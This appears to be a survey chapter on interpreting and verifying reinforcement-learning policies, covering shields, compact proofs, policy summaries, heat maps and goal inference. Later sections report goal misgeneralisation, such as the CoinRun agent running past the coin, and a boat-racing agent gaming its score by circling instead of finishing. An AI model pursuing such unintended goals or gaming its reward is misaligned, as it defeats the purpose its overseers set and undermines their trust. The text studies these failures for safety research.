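Faster software can't remove all of the difference between trees and networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer several questions about a single decision for trees, linear models and ReLU networks, considering only models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

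Suppose that a robot has three such inputs: whether its battery is low (L), whether it is night (N) and whether it can see a can (C). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the robot recharges if 2L + N − C ≥ 2. On a low battery, at night and with no can in sight, the score is 3 and the robot recharges. We could ask:

- What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? Here it is one input, since with a high battery the score would be 1.
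- Is "low battery and night" a sufficient reason, meaning that it guarantees the decision whatever the other input is? Yes, because the score is then at least 2.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason? It has two inputs, since no single input guarantees a score of 2.
- If we know only that the battery is low, in how many cases does the robot recharge? In three out of four.

With three inputs these questions are easy for any model. The table gives the difficulty for large ones:

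| Question | Trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the cases | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

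Checking a sufficient reason is the problem closest to verifying a rule about a policy, such as "on a low battery at night, it always recharges". For a tree, a program can follow every branch compatible with the rule's conditions and check that all the leaves give the same action. For a linear model, it can set the remaining inputs to their least favourable values and check that the action doesn't change. Neither method works for a network, where the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

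Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a tree, though it is easy for a linear model. Exact counting is hard for a linear model, but Barceló and colleagues prove that the count can be approximated quickly, and that under standard assumptions this is impossible for networks. They also show that, under a less common assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for a restricted type of network with 36 layers than for one with 6.

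These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to analyse. They also measure work relative to the model's size, which favours trees in the comparison. A tree that determines whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are "yes" needs over a million leaves, whereas a small network can do the same calculation. Even if the work of analysing the tree is polynomial in its size, it may exceed the work of analysing the network.

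The proofs don't depend on whether the model was trained on reward or on labels, so a neural policy is as hard to prove things about as a neural classifier. For the policy, there are also questions about whole episodes.

### 500 random queries

Kohler and colleagues tested how verification time grows in practice, using students from their collection of about 40,000 small policies. For each environment, they generated 500 random queries, each pairing a range of states with a range of actions. The verifier had to determine whether any state in the first range led the policy to an action in the second. For a lunar lander, such a query could check whether the policy ever pushes towards the ground when the lander is already close to it.

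They timed only the queries for which the verifier proved that no such state exists, and found that the time rose steeply with a network's program size and with the time it took to compute an action. They call this relationship exponential, citing Barceló and colleagues for the claim that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. But Barceló and colleagues proved which complexity class each problem belongs to and did not prove a growth rate. The experiment covered only four sizes of small ReLU networks and no trees, so it doesn't show whether trees are faster to verify.

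Each query concerned a single decision and included no model of the environment. The verifier may find a state in which the lander pushes towards the ground, but the lander may never reach that state, or may recover from it. A policy that passes this query could still crash by drifting sideways. Kohler and colleagues consider it an open problem to design queries that cover all the risks, and random queries are useful mainly for measuring speed.

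### Shields

A shield can guarantee a property without any analysis of the network. It is a separate program that checks the state at every step and blocks actions that are too risky, leaving the network to choose among the rest. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a shield from a safety specification, a maximum acceptable risk, and a model with a finite number of states and actions.

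A program first works out the lowest probability of violating the specification from each state within the next h steps, assuming that the agent always takes the safest action. The risk of a particular action a is then

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A state is "safe" if every action has an acceptable risk, "critical" if only some do, "dangerous" if none does, and "unsafe" if the violation has already happened. (This use of "critical" has nothing to do with the return.) In a dangerous state, the shield permits only the action with the lowest risk.

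When the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, the battery has a 0.4 probability of running flat. If the acceptable risk is zero, the high-battery state is safe and the low-battery state is critical, because there the shield blocks searching but allows waiting and recharging. If the acceptable risk is 0.5, the shield always allows searching. This limit applies to each action separately and assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield would therefore allow the robot to search five times on a low battery, with a 92% chance of running flat at least once.

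Shields are usually large lookup tables, which are as hard to read as a network. Rieder and colleagues explain them with small decision trees at several levels. In one example, an operator asks why a car 4 metres from an obstacle can't keep its speed. A tree for the whole system classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A more detailed tree for critical states shows that only braking is allowed below 5 metres. A diagram of possible futures shows that after one more step at this speed, even braking would not prevent a collision.

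The table gives the number of entries in the shields and the number of nodes in the trees for a motorway simulation and an aircraft that has to taxi along a centre line:

| Task | Lookup table | Single tree | Tree for the whole system | Detailed trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
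| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. Splitting the tree into levels helps with the larger shields but makes little difference to some of the others. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and haven't yet tested the trees on people. The trees also rely partly on features a person supplied, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. However, they are exact, in that the tree for the whole system classifies every state in the model correctly.

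A shield faithfully describes what the combined system won't do, even if we don't understand the network inside it. It doesn't predict which of the permitted actions the network will choose, and in a safe state it permits every action. This is enough to know that the car keeps its distance, but not to know where it is going.

### Proofs built from an account of the mechanism

Proofs can also test whether an explanation of a network's internal calculations is faithful. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries this on 151 small transformers, the type of network used for language models. Each had learned from examples, not from reward, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

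A program can try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which proves that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average. This is impossible for larger networks, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of the mechanism. They found that the order of the numbers hardly matters. The networks give much more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copy the number that gets the most attention.

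One proof uses the network's structure to show that the network is right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences, each containing at most three different numbers. That leaves roughly 64³ (about 262,000) cases to check. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for everything the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
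|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees almost as much. The third is shorter still, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy for networks that are almost always right. The gap of about 30 percentage points measures how much the approximations leave out. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees were better for networks that matched the simple account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations of a network's mechanism, however those explanations were produced.

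The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each with a small error. When they assumed the worst-case combination of these errors, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

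No one in this study tried to prove anything about a policy. In a closed loop, a proof would have to combine worst-case errors across the steps of an episode as well as across the parts of the network, so the guarantee would probably weaken faster, except in environments where mistakes correct themselves. These experiments support the idea that better understanding gives better proofs, but they don't show that this approach will work for a network of practical size.

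### Wrong models and missing specifications

A valid proof can mislead if its model of the environment is wrong. The simplified Pong has no friction and no slow balls, and the proof for the cart and pole used approximate physics. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they couldn't attempt to prove correctness and settled for robustness. A shield also depends on its model. If the model assumes that a car can stop within 5 metres, the shield will approve actions that lead to a crash when the road is icy.

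The specification can also easily omit something important. A proof that a car keeps 20 metres from other vehicles doesn't cover pedestrians. Similarly, neither a perfect return nor a proof that the pole stays up would have revealed the wobble in the unstable cart-pole policies.

Both requirements are hard to meet for a language-model agent that edits software or browses the web. Its environment includes people and their programs, and it is hard to see how anyone could write "does what the user wants" as a formula. We can still prove narrow properties of the software around the agent, for example that the agent can't write to a certain folder, but these proofs describe the restrictions on the agent, not its policy.

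### People misread formal statements

Even a correct proof of the right property is a useful description only if people understand the specification. Researchers often write specifications in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A car that brakes only after a collision satisfies the formula "always, if an obstacle is near, then eventually brake", which a reader could mistake for a guarantee of safety.

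In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people detect such problems. They showed 62 adults the starting position of a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. The participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases and received a bonus for correct answers.

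Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were biased towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. This is the most dangerous kind of mistake, because the person approves a specification that permits the failure it should rule out. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

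Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, and neither did the formulas' complexity. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but there were only 13 of them. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed or assumed that formal specifications are interpretable. None had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

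The task was harder than reading a formula, since participants had to consider every plan the formula allowed. People seem to do better with simpler tasks and a suitable interface. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used an interface to ask about an agent's behaviour through temporal-logic queries, which most could read and write. Some still confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored constraints on what happened between two events. Someone relying on a proof also has to judge whether a specification rules out every failure, which is harder than understanding a query.

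Writing specifications is difficult too. *Right or Wrong* (2024) reports that novices wrote correct properties in 37% of their attempts in relational logic, the type they found easiest. They did worse in temporal logic, where their formulas were often too permissive. An unsafe policy could provably satisfy such a formula.

Experts also make mistakes. The printed formula for the rules of VIPER's simplified Pong uses "or" to join statements of the form "if the state is in region i, then the next state is …". Such a statement is automatically true when the state is in a different region, so the printed version would let the ball jump anywhere, and no policy could be proved correct. Bastani and colleagues did prove their repaired tree correct, so their program presumably used the right formula. A similar mistake elsewhere could instead let a faulty policy pass.

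Researchers are now looking for ways to save people from writing the formulas themselves. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to translate requirements from English and explain which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the sentence. This makes the formula easier to check, but someone still has to notice if the explanation is wrong. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that works out the formula from a person's answers to plain-language questions and from examples of behaviour the person has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Its demonstration with a delivery robot used a simulated person, so it did not test whether real people would label the examples reliably.

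## Can people predict a policy from selected examples or heat maps?

People who can't read a network's weights, or a formula about its behaviour, can still watch it act. Watching everything a policy does would take too long, so researchers have developed policy summaries, which are short selections of clips meant to convey the whole policy. They also use heat maps, or saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced an action. Most studies ask people which of two agents plays better or what goal an agent seems to pursue. Predicting an agent's next action is a more demanding test, and people have done much worse on it.

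### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used method for summarising policies, in 2018. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, give its score for the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. This is the loss from taking the worst action instead of the best, which VIPER also uses to weight states. Here are the Q-values for two invented states in a maze game like Ms. Pac-Man:

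| State | Left | Right | Up | Down | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghost nearby | 52 | 50 | 49 | 51 | 52 − 49 = 3 |
| Ghost close on the right | 48 | 4 | 46 | 45 | 48 − 4 = 44 |

HIGHLIGHTS would choose the second state, where one move is a disaster. With the settings from the original experiments, it works as follows:

1. The agent plays, and the program scores every state it reaches.
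2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the program adds a clip around the current state. If it already has five, the new clip replaces the lowest-scoring one, provided the current state scores higher.
3. Each clip is 40 states long and includes the ten states after the important one. The program then skips 50 states before considering another clip, to avoid overlaps.
4. After 50 games, the remaining five clips are the summary.

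The highest-scoring states may all look alike, so a summary could show five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces the old state if the new one scores higher. This lets a less important but different situation stay in the summary.

Huber and colleagues changed the score for the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions. Their agents largely ignored some actions, whose Q-values could therefore be arbitrarily low, so they subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. In the table, this lowers the score of the ghost state from 44 to 2, because three of the four moves are safe. The new score favours states with a single good move, but it can be low for such a state if two actions have the same effect. "Left" and "up-left" are often interchangeable in this game,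 and if the network gives them equal Q-values that are the highest, the score is zero however dangerous the other moves are.

### Which agent plays better?

In the two 2018 experiments, with 40 and 48 online participants, people watched summaries of three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for different lengths of time and chose the better agent of each pair. Participants did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with randomly sampled clips. The diversity variant improved results further on the hardest comparison, between the two agents closest in skill.

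Huber and colleagues ran a study with 133 participants and three agents trained on different rewards. One agent was rewarded with the ordinary game score, one only for eating power pills, and one with the ordinary score plus a penalty whenever a ghost caught it. Participants saw five clips of each agent, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, and about half of them saw the clips overlaid with a heat map. They described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. The groups that saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better at judging strategies and choosing agents.

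The advantage doesn't carry over to every environment. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out what agents prioritised. People did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones in Ms. Pac-Man (159 participants across all conditions), but not in a motorway simulation (127 participants). Septon and colleagues suggest that behaviour on the motorway varies too little for the choice of clips to matter.

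### Clips of two agents disagreeing

HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, so two good agents may appear in similar critical states doing the same sensible thing. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, show viewers where the agents differ. One agent plays while the program asks the other what it would do in each state. When they disagree, the second agent gets to follow its own choice for a few steps, and the program compares where the two end up:

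importance = |V(state reached by the first agent) − V(state reached by the second)|

V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, after they are put on a common scale. If two cars disagree about whether to overtake on the left or the right but soon reach the same position, the disagreement has zero importance and is unlikely to appear in the summary.

Amitai and Amir tested 74 participants on three agents trained to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Participants who were shown where two agents disagreed identified the better one significantly more often than the HIGHLIGHTS group in all three pairings, including 55,000 against 50,000. Some participants in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one of its clips showed the frog jumping between logs.

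In a second study, with 45 participants and the motorway simulation, disagreement clips did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent all happened to show it in the bottom lane. In another, they did somewhat worse because an agent trained to keep its distance happened to have an empty lane and drove fast. With only five clips, such coincidences can easily mislead viewers. A summary of disagreements also leaves out any fault that both agents share.

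### Predicting the next action

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked 147 participants to predict actions in states they had not seen. In one task, a policy chose which of two drugs to give a simulated HIV patient, based on six measurements, with the medical names disguised. In the other, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and each colour gave a different reward.

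Lage and colleagues considered two ways in which people might generalise from examples. They might find the most similar example and copy its action (imitation), or work out what the agent wants and how it would get it (reward inference, a method discussed in the next section). For each way, a program selected the examples from which a simulated learner of that kind could best reconstruct the policy. The simulated learners usually did much worse with examples selected for the other kind. People's average accuracy was as follows:

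| Task | Examples selected for imitation | Examples selected for reward inference | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation and only one described reward inference. As expected, they did significantly better with the examples selected for imitation. The layout may have contributed, because these examples appeared as separate states and the others as short sequences.

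In the grid, 27% of participants described reward inference and 15% described imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. The choice of examples made no significant difference. Participants who described reward inference were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour.

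A summary built for the wrong kind of reasoning did worse in one of the two tasks. Even with the better summaries, people predicted individual actions wrongly more than half the time, too often for their predictions to be reliable.

### How a heat map works

Several methods calculate how much each pixel influenced an output. Gradient methods estimate how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Occlusion methods cover or blur part of the image and measure the effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Huber and colleagues used, starts from the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels.

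Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1 to its sum. One common rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance in proportion to the positive ones, so the inputs receive 4, 2 and 0. In some layers, Huber and colleagues instead gave all the relevance to the largest contributor, which here would mean 6, 0 and 0. Their maps for Ms. Pac-Man focused on the area around the player, whereas the common rule highlighted much of the maze.

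A basic check of a heat map is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and see whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't reflect what the network has learned. The maps in this study did depend on the trained weights, but not enough on those in the last layers, which turn detected features into values for each action, so they did not distinguish well between actions. Such a map may show what the network responds to in general without explaining why the network chose left instead of right.

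Adding heat maps to the clips made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that the maps helped participants identify what an agent relied on. In earlier studies that Huber and colleagues review, heat maps helped people predict the output of image classifiers, but people were still right only about 60% of the time. Two studies of reinforcement learning agents found that heat maps gave no clear advantage in predicting actions. This is weak evidence that heat maps are less useful for policies than for classifiers, because the studies used different tasks and maps.

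### From a heat map to an explanation

A bright patch on a ghost could mean that the agent is fleeing from the ghost or chasing it. Moving or removing the ghost and watching how the agent responds can show which. Researchers ran a similar test in Pong when they stopped the opponent's paddle from following the ball. In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen used interventions like these on Atari games to test explanations drawn from heat maps. They concluded that heat maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but not for explaining it.

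Septon and colleagues also warn that heat maps may not match what the network has learned, and cite a 2022 benchmark of heat maps for Atari agents by Huber, Limmer and André. They used reward decomposition instead, which trains the network to estimate a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The agent adds up these values and takes the action with the highest total. For example, a driving agent might estimate 6 points for speed and 1 for lane position if it goes left, but 2 and 4 if it goes right. The totals are 7 and 6, so it goes left, and a viewer can see that speed made the difference.

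These numbers are faithful to the last step of the decision, because the agent chooses by adding them. They don't show how the network computed each number, and they are available only if the developers trained the network this way.

In both the motorway and the Ms. Pac-Man studies, participants who saw the separate values judged agents' priorities significantly better than those who saw only clips. The method still failed when priorities were close. One Ms. Pac-Man agent slightly preferred eating blue ghosts to eating ordinary pills, and these shares of participants recognised it:

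| | Random states | HIGHLIGHTS states |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 12% | 30% |
| Still images with separate values | 20% | 31% |

Participants could choose either reward or say that the agent was indifferent, so random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. In the motorway study, people who saw the separate values were right more often than the others but no more confident.

### Summaries written by a language model

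*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces the clips with text. An agent plays 50 episodes in a small grid world, and a program translates all of the agent's observations and actions into simple sentences. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then uses this log to write ten summaries of the agent's strategy, and the program picks one that is neither the most generic nor the most specific.

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each of several agents and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81% of their points on average, and the students accepted 82% of the model's points, with half credit for partial matches. They rejected, for example, the claim that one agent frequently checks nearby tiles for walls. This method compares the model's summaries with what the students noticed in short videos, so it can't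 reveal faults the videos don't show. The main insights listed for one agent describe it as efficient but don't mention that it failed in 7% of 500 test episodes.

In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred text summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips. Participants also had to match a summary to one of three videos of different agents. According to the abstract, text matched or surpassed the clips on this task, but the difference was not significant on any of the three questions, so the study does not show that text helps people recognise an agent better than clips do.

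Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had access only to the log, not the agent's network, so its reasons were guesses. In the terms used earlier, they were plausible, but nobody had tested whether they were faithful.

### Tracing a tree, a list or a network

A person who has the policy itself can calculate its actions instead of guessing them from examples. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) tested how easily people can do this in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave 15 participants a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network for balancing a pole on a cart. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action and every "no" leads to the next question. Participants worked out each policy's action in five states.

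Participants in Silva and colleagues' study rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network for interpretability and usability, and finished significantly faster with them. Silva and colleagues don't report how many answers were right.

Silva and colleagues had made the network manageable by limiting its weights to two possible values and removing the non-linear steps, so participants were comparing the tree and the list with a simplified linear policy. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The study supports the view that people find small trees easier to work through than networks. It doesn't show whether a tree would help people predict a network, because the researchers trained the trees on reward instead of fitting them to a network.

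### What the clips leave out

A HIGHLIGHTS summary with the original settings contains 200 states from 50 games. A viewer may learn from it how the agent usually handles danger, but it gives little information about situations unlike any in the clips.

Randomly chosen episodes allow a statistical estimate of how often an agent fails. An agent that fails in 45% of episodes still has a 5% chance of completing five random episodes without a failure (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five good episodes rule out only failure rates above about 45%, with 95% confidence. Concluding with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 random episodes without a failure. Clips selected for importance don't allow this calculation because they aren't a random sample, and they could make an agent look better or worse than it usually is.

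Selecting states by importance also shares a weakness with VIPER's weights, because both rely on the agent's own Q-values. In the ghost example, suppose the network wrongly estimates that moving right is worth 49 instead of 4. The agent walks into the ghost, but the state's importance is only 49 − 45 = 4, about the same as in the empty corridor, so HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave out the clip a safety inspector most needs to see.

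Someone worried about a particular situation can put the agent in it and watch. Huber and colleagues mention a system by Hayes and colleagues that lets users describe a situation and ask what the agent would do. Users can ask about states that no automatic selection would include, but only if they think of them.

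## Can a policy be summarised by its goal?

A reinforcement learning policy's goal seems to be known in advance, because its designers wrote down the reward they trained it on. If the policy is good at collecting that reward, the one-line summary "it maximises this reward" could be enough to predict its behaviour, even in situations that no extracted rule or video clip covers. This is probably the best reason to expect policies to be easier to summarise than other networks.

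The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the argument its general form. We could predict a chess computer's next move by studying its circuits or program, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The computer doesn't need to have desires like a person's, as long as the assumption gives good predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, especially when the task involves planning.

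A goal can summarise a policy briefly because it leaves the planning to the reader. "It tries to win" describes a strong Go program in four words, but only a player as strong as the program could work out its next move from them. For the can-collecting robot, the goal takes longer to describe than the policy. To derive "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low", a reader would need the discount factor, the transition probabilities, and the rewards for searching, waiting and running out of battery.

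### A coin that was always on the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can reliably earn its reward while pursuing something else. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

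The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a policy keeps its skills outside its training conditions but pursues a different goal. Dying or getting stuck would have been a failure of capability instead. "It collects coins" and "it goes right" had predicted the same behaviour on every training level, much as the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle moved together in Pong. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin far less often.

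In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. The agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there, which established that it was going right. However, the critic, the part of the network that estimates the return, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to its estimates. Inferring the agent's goal from either the reward (the coin) or the critic's estimates (the wall) would therefore have misdescribed its behaviour.

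They found similar behaviour in three maze games:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

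Later work supports the basic finding. The project page *Goal Misgeneralization* repeats the CoinRun result, but describes its videos as cherry-picked, so they show that the failure can happen, not how often. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. Such an agent doesn't prefer the end of the level to the coin, because it has no information about the coin. But Langosco and colleagues' agents may have responded to the coin a little, since they missed it less often than an agent unable to see it would have.

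*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training that aims to minimise a policy's worst regret across levels, instead of maximising its average return. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return on a given level. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, a policy that ignores it loses only about 1% of its average return, so training on the average may not correct the fault. Minimising the worst regret concentrates training on the levels where ignoring the coin lowers the return. In randomly generated grid worlds, the standard method led to goal misgeneralisation and the regret-based methods were more robust to it, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The approach can only help if the level generator can produce levels where the two goals require different behaviour.

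### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect a trained policy to aim at reward. In REINFORCE, reward is only a multiplier in the weight update. The update strengthens the calculations that led to rewarded actions, but the network doesn't have to represent reward.

Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the calculations that lead the robot to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. By Turner's definition, an agent optimises reward only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

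Training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every level, training favours policies that seek red objects as much as policies that seek the goal. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants.

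The can-collecting robot can try every action often enough for Q-learning to find the best policy, so "it maximises its reward" exactly describes the policy in its finished table. Turner points out that an agent in the real world can't try every action that often, because doing so would soon destroy it.

The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. It concerns methods like REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. Turner had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. An agent that plans by searching for actions with a high predicted reward does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it. The reward can also be a better guide to behaviour than the designers' intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly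 by crashing round in circles. This behaviour would have been much easier to predict by assuming that the agent maximised its score than by assuming that it tried to win the race.

Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent steers towards from the measure of success that shapes it during learning. Only the steering continues after training stops. The reward is a goal in the second sense, and we can't assume that the policy steers towards it. The difference hardly matters for predicting behaviour in situations like those in training, because a capable policy will collect the reward there whatever it is steering towards.

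### Many rewards fit one policy

We could instead try to infer the goal from the policy's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy, or recordings of its behaviour, and a model of the environment, then searches for a reward that would make the behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. Each observed choice rules out the rewards under which another action would have had a higher Q-value, but many rewards usually remain.

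Here are the Q-values for the can-collecting robot under three different rewards, with the same probabilities and discount as before:

| Reward | High: search | High: wait | Low: search | Low: wait | Low: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For cans, as before | 5 | 3.5 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 for each recharge, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 1 at every step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

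The policy "search when high, recharge when low" is optimal in all three cases. A robot that earns reward only for recharging still searches when its battery is high, because searching is the only way to run the battery down. With a constant reward, every policy is optimal.

The two goals would lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Suppose there are no more loose cans in the office, but people still bring cans to a robot that waits. A robot whose goal is to collect cans should now wait, if it has information about the change, while one whose goal is to recharge should keep searching. The actual robot will also keep searching, because its rule depends only on the battery level, and an observer might conclude that its goal had been to recharge all along.

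Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which policy is best. In principle, an observer can resolve most of the remaining ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough environments with different transition probabilities.

Inferring the reward can predict an agent's actions very well when the method's assumptions hold. Lage and colleagues used a coloured grid in which the agent planned optimally. From 24 examples, a program that inferred the reward for each colour predicted 91% of the agent's other actions, compared with 63% for a program that copied similar examples. The first program was given the map and the features that mattered, which made its task much easier. In a small Pac-Man game and the HIV simulator, copying generally predicted actions more accurately than inferring the reward.

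### Wrong goals and bad planning

An agent that runs past a coin may not want it, or may want it but fail to recognise it. To study this kind of ambiguity, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that turns a reward into a policy: π = p(R). They prove that any reward fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner. All of the following accounts fit the can-collecting robot:

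- It values nothing, and its planner outputs "search when high, recharge when low" whatever the reward is.
- It gets 1 for each action that follows this rule, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- It gets −1 for each such action, and its planner picks the lowest immediate reward.
- It hates cans, and its planner always chooses the worst way to avoid them.

Watching the robot in more environments won't necessarily help, because a bad planner can explain whatever it does there too.

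Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account, which they define as the one that the shortest computer program can generate, isn't enough. Any reward and planner that fit the policy also generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three accounts consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an account can be. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so the account in which the robot loves cans is about as simple as the one in which it hates them.

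They also conjecture, but have not proved, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than these artificial ones, because it has to specify every bias in the person's thinking.

Critics reply that the same argument would show that simplicity is no help in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, but we could instead invent "laws" that merely list everything that happens. A sensible account of a person may be long, but so is any description of the person's behaviour, and the sensible account could still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. This seems a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't remove the problem of reversed signs, which requires some further assumption about the agent.

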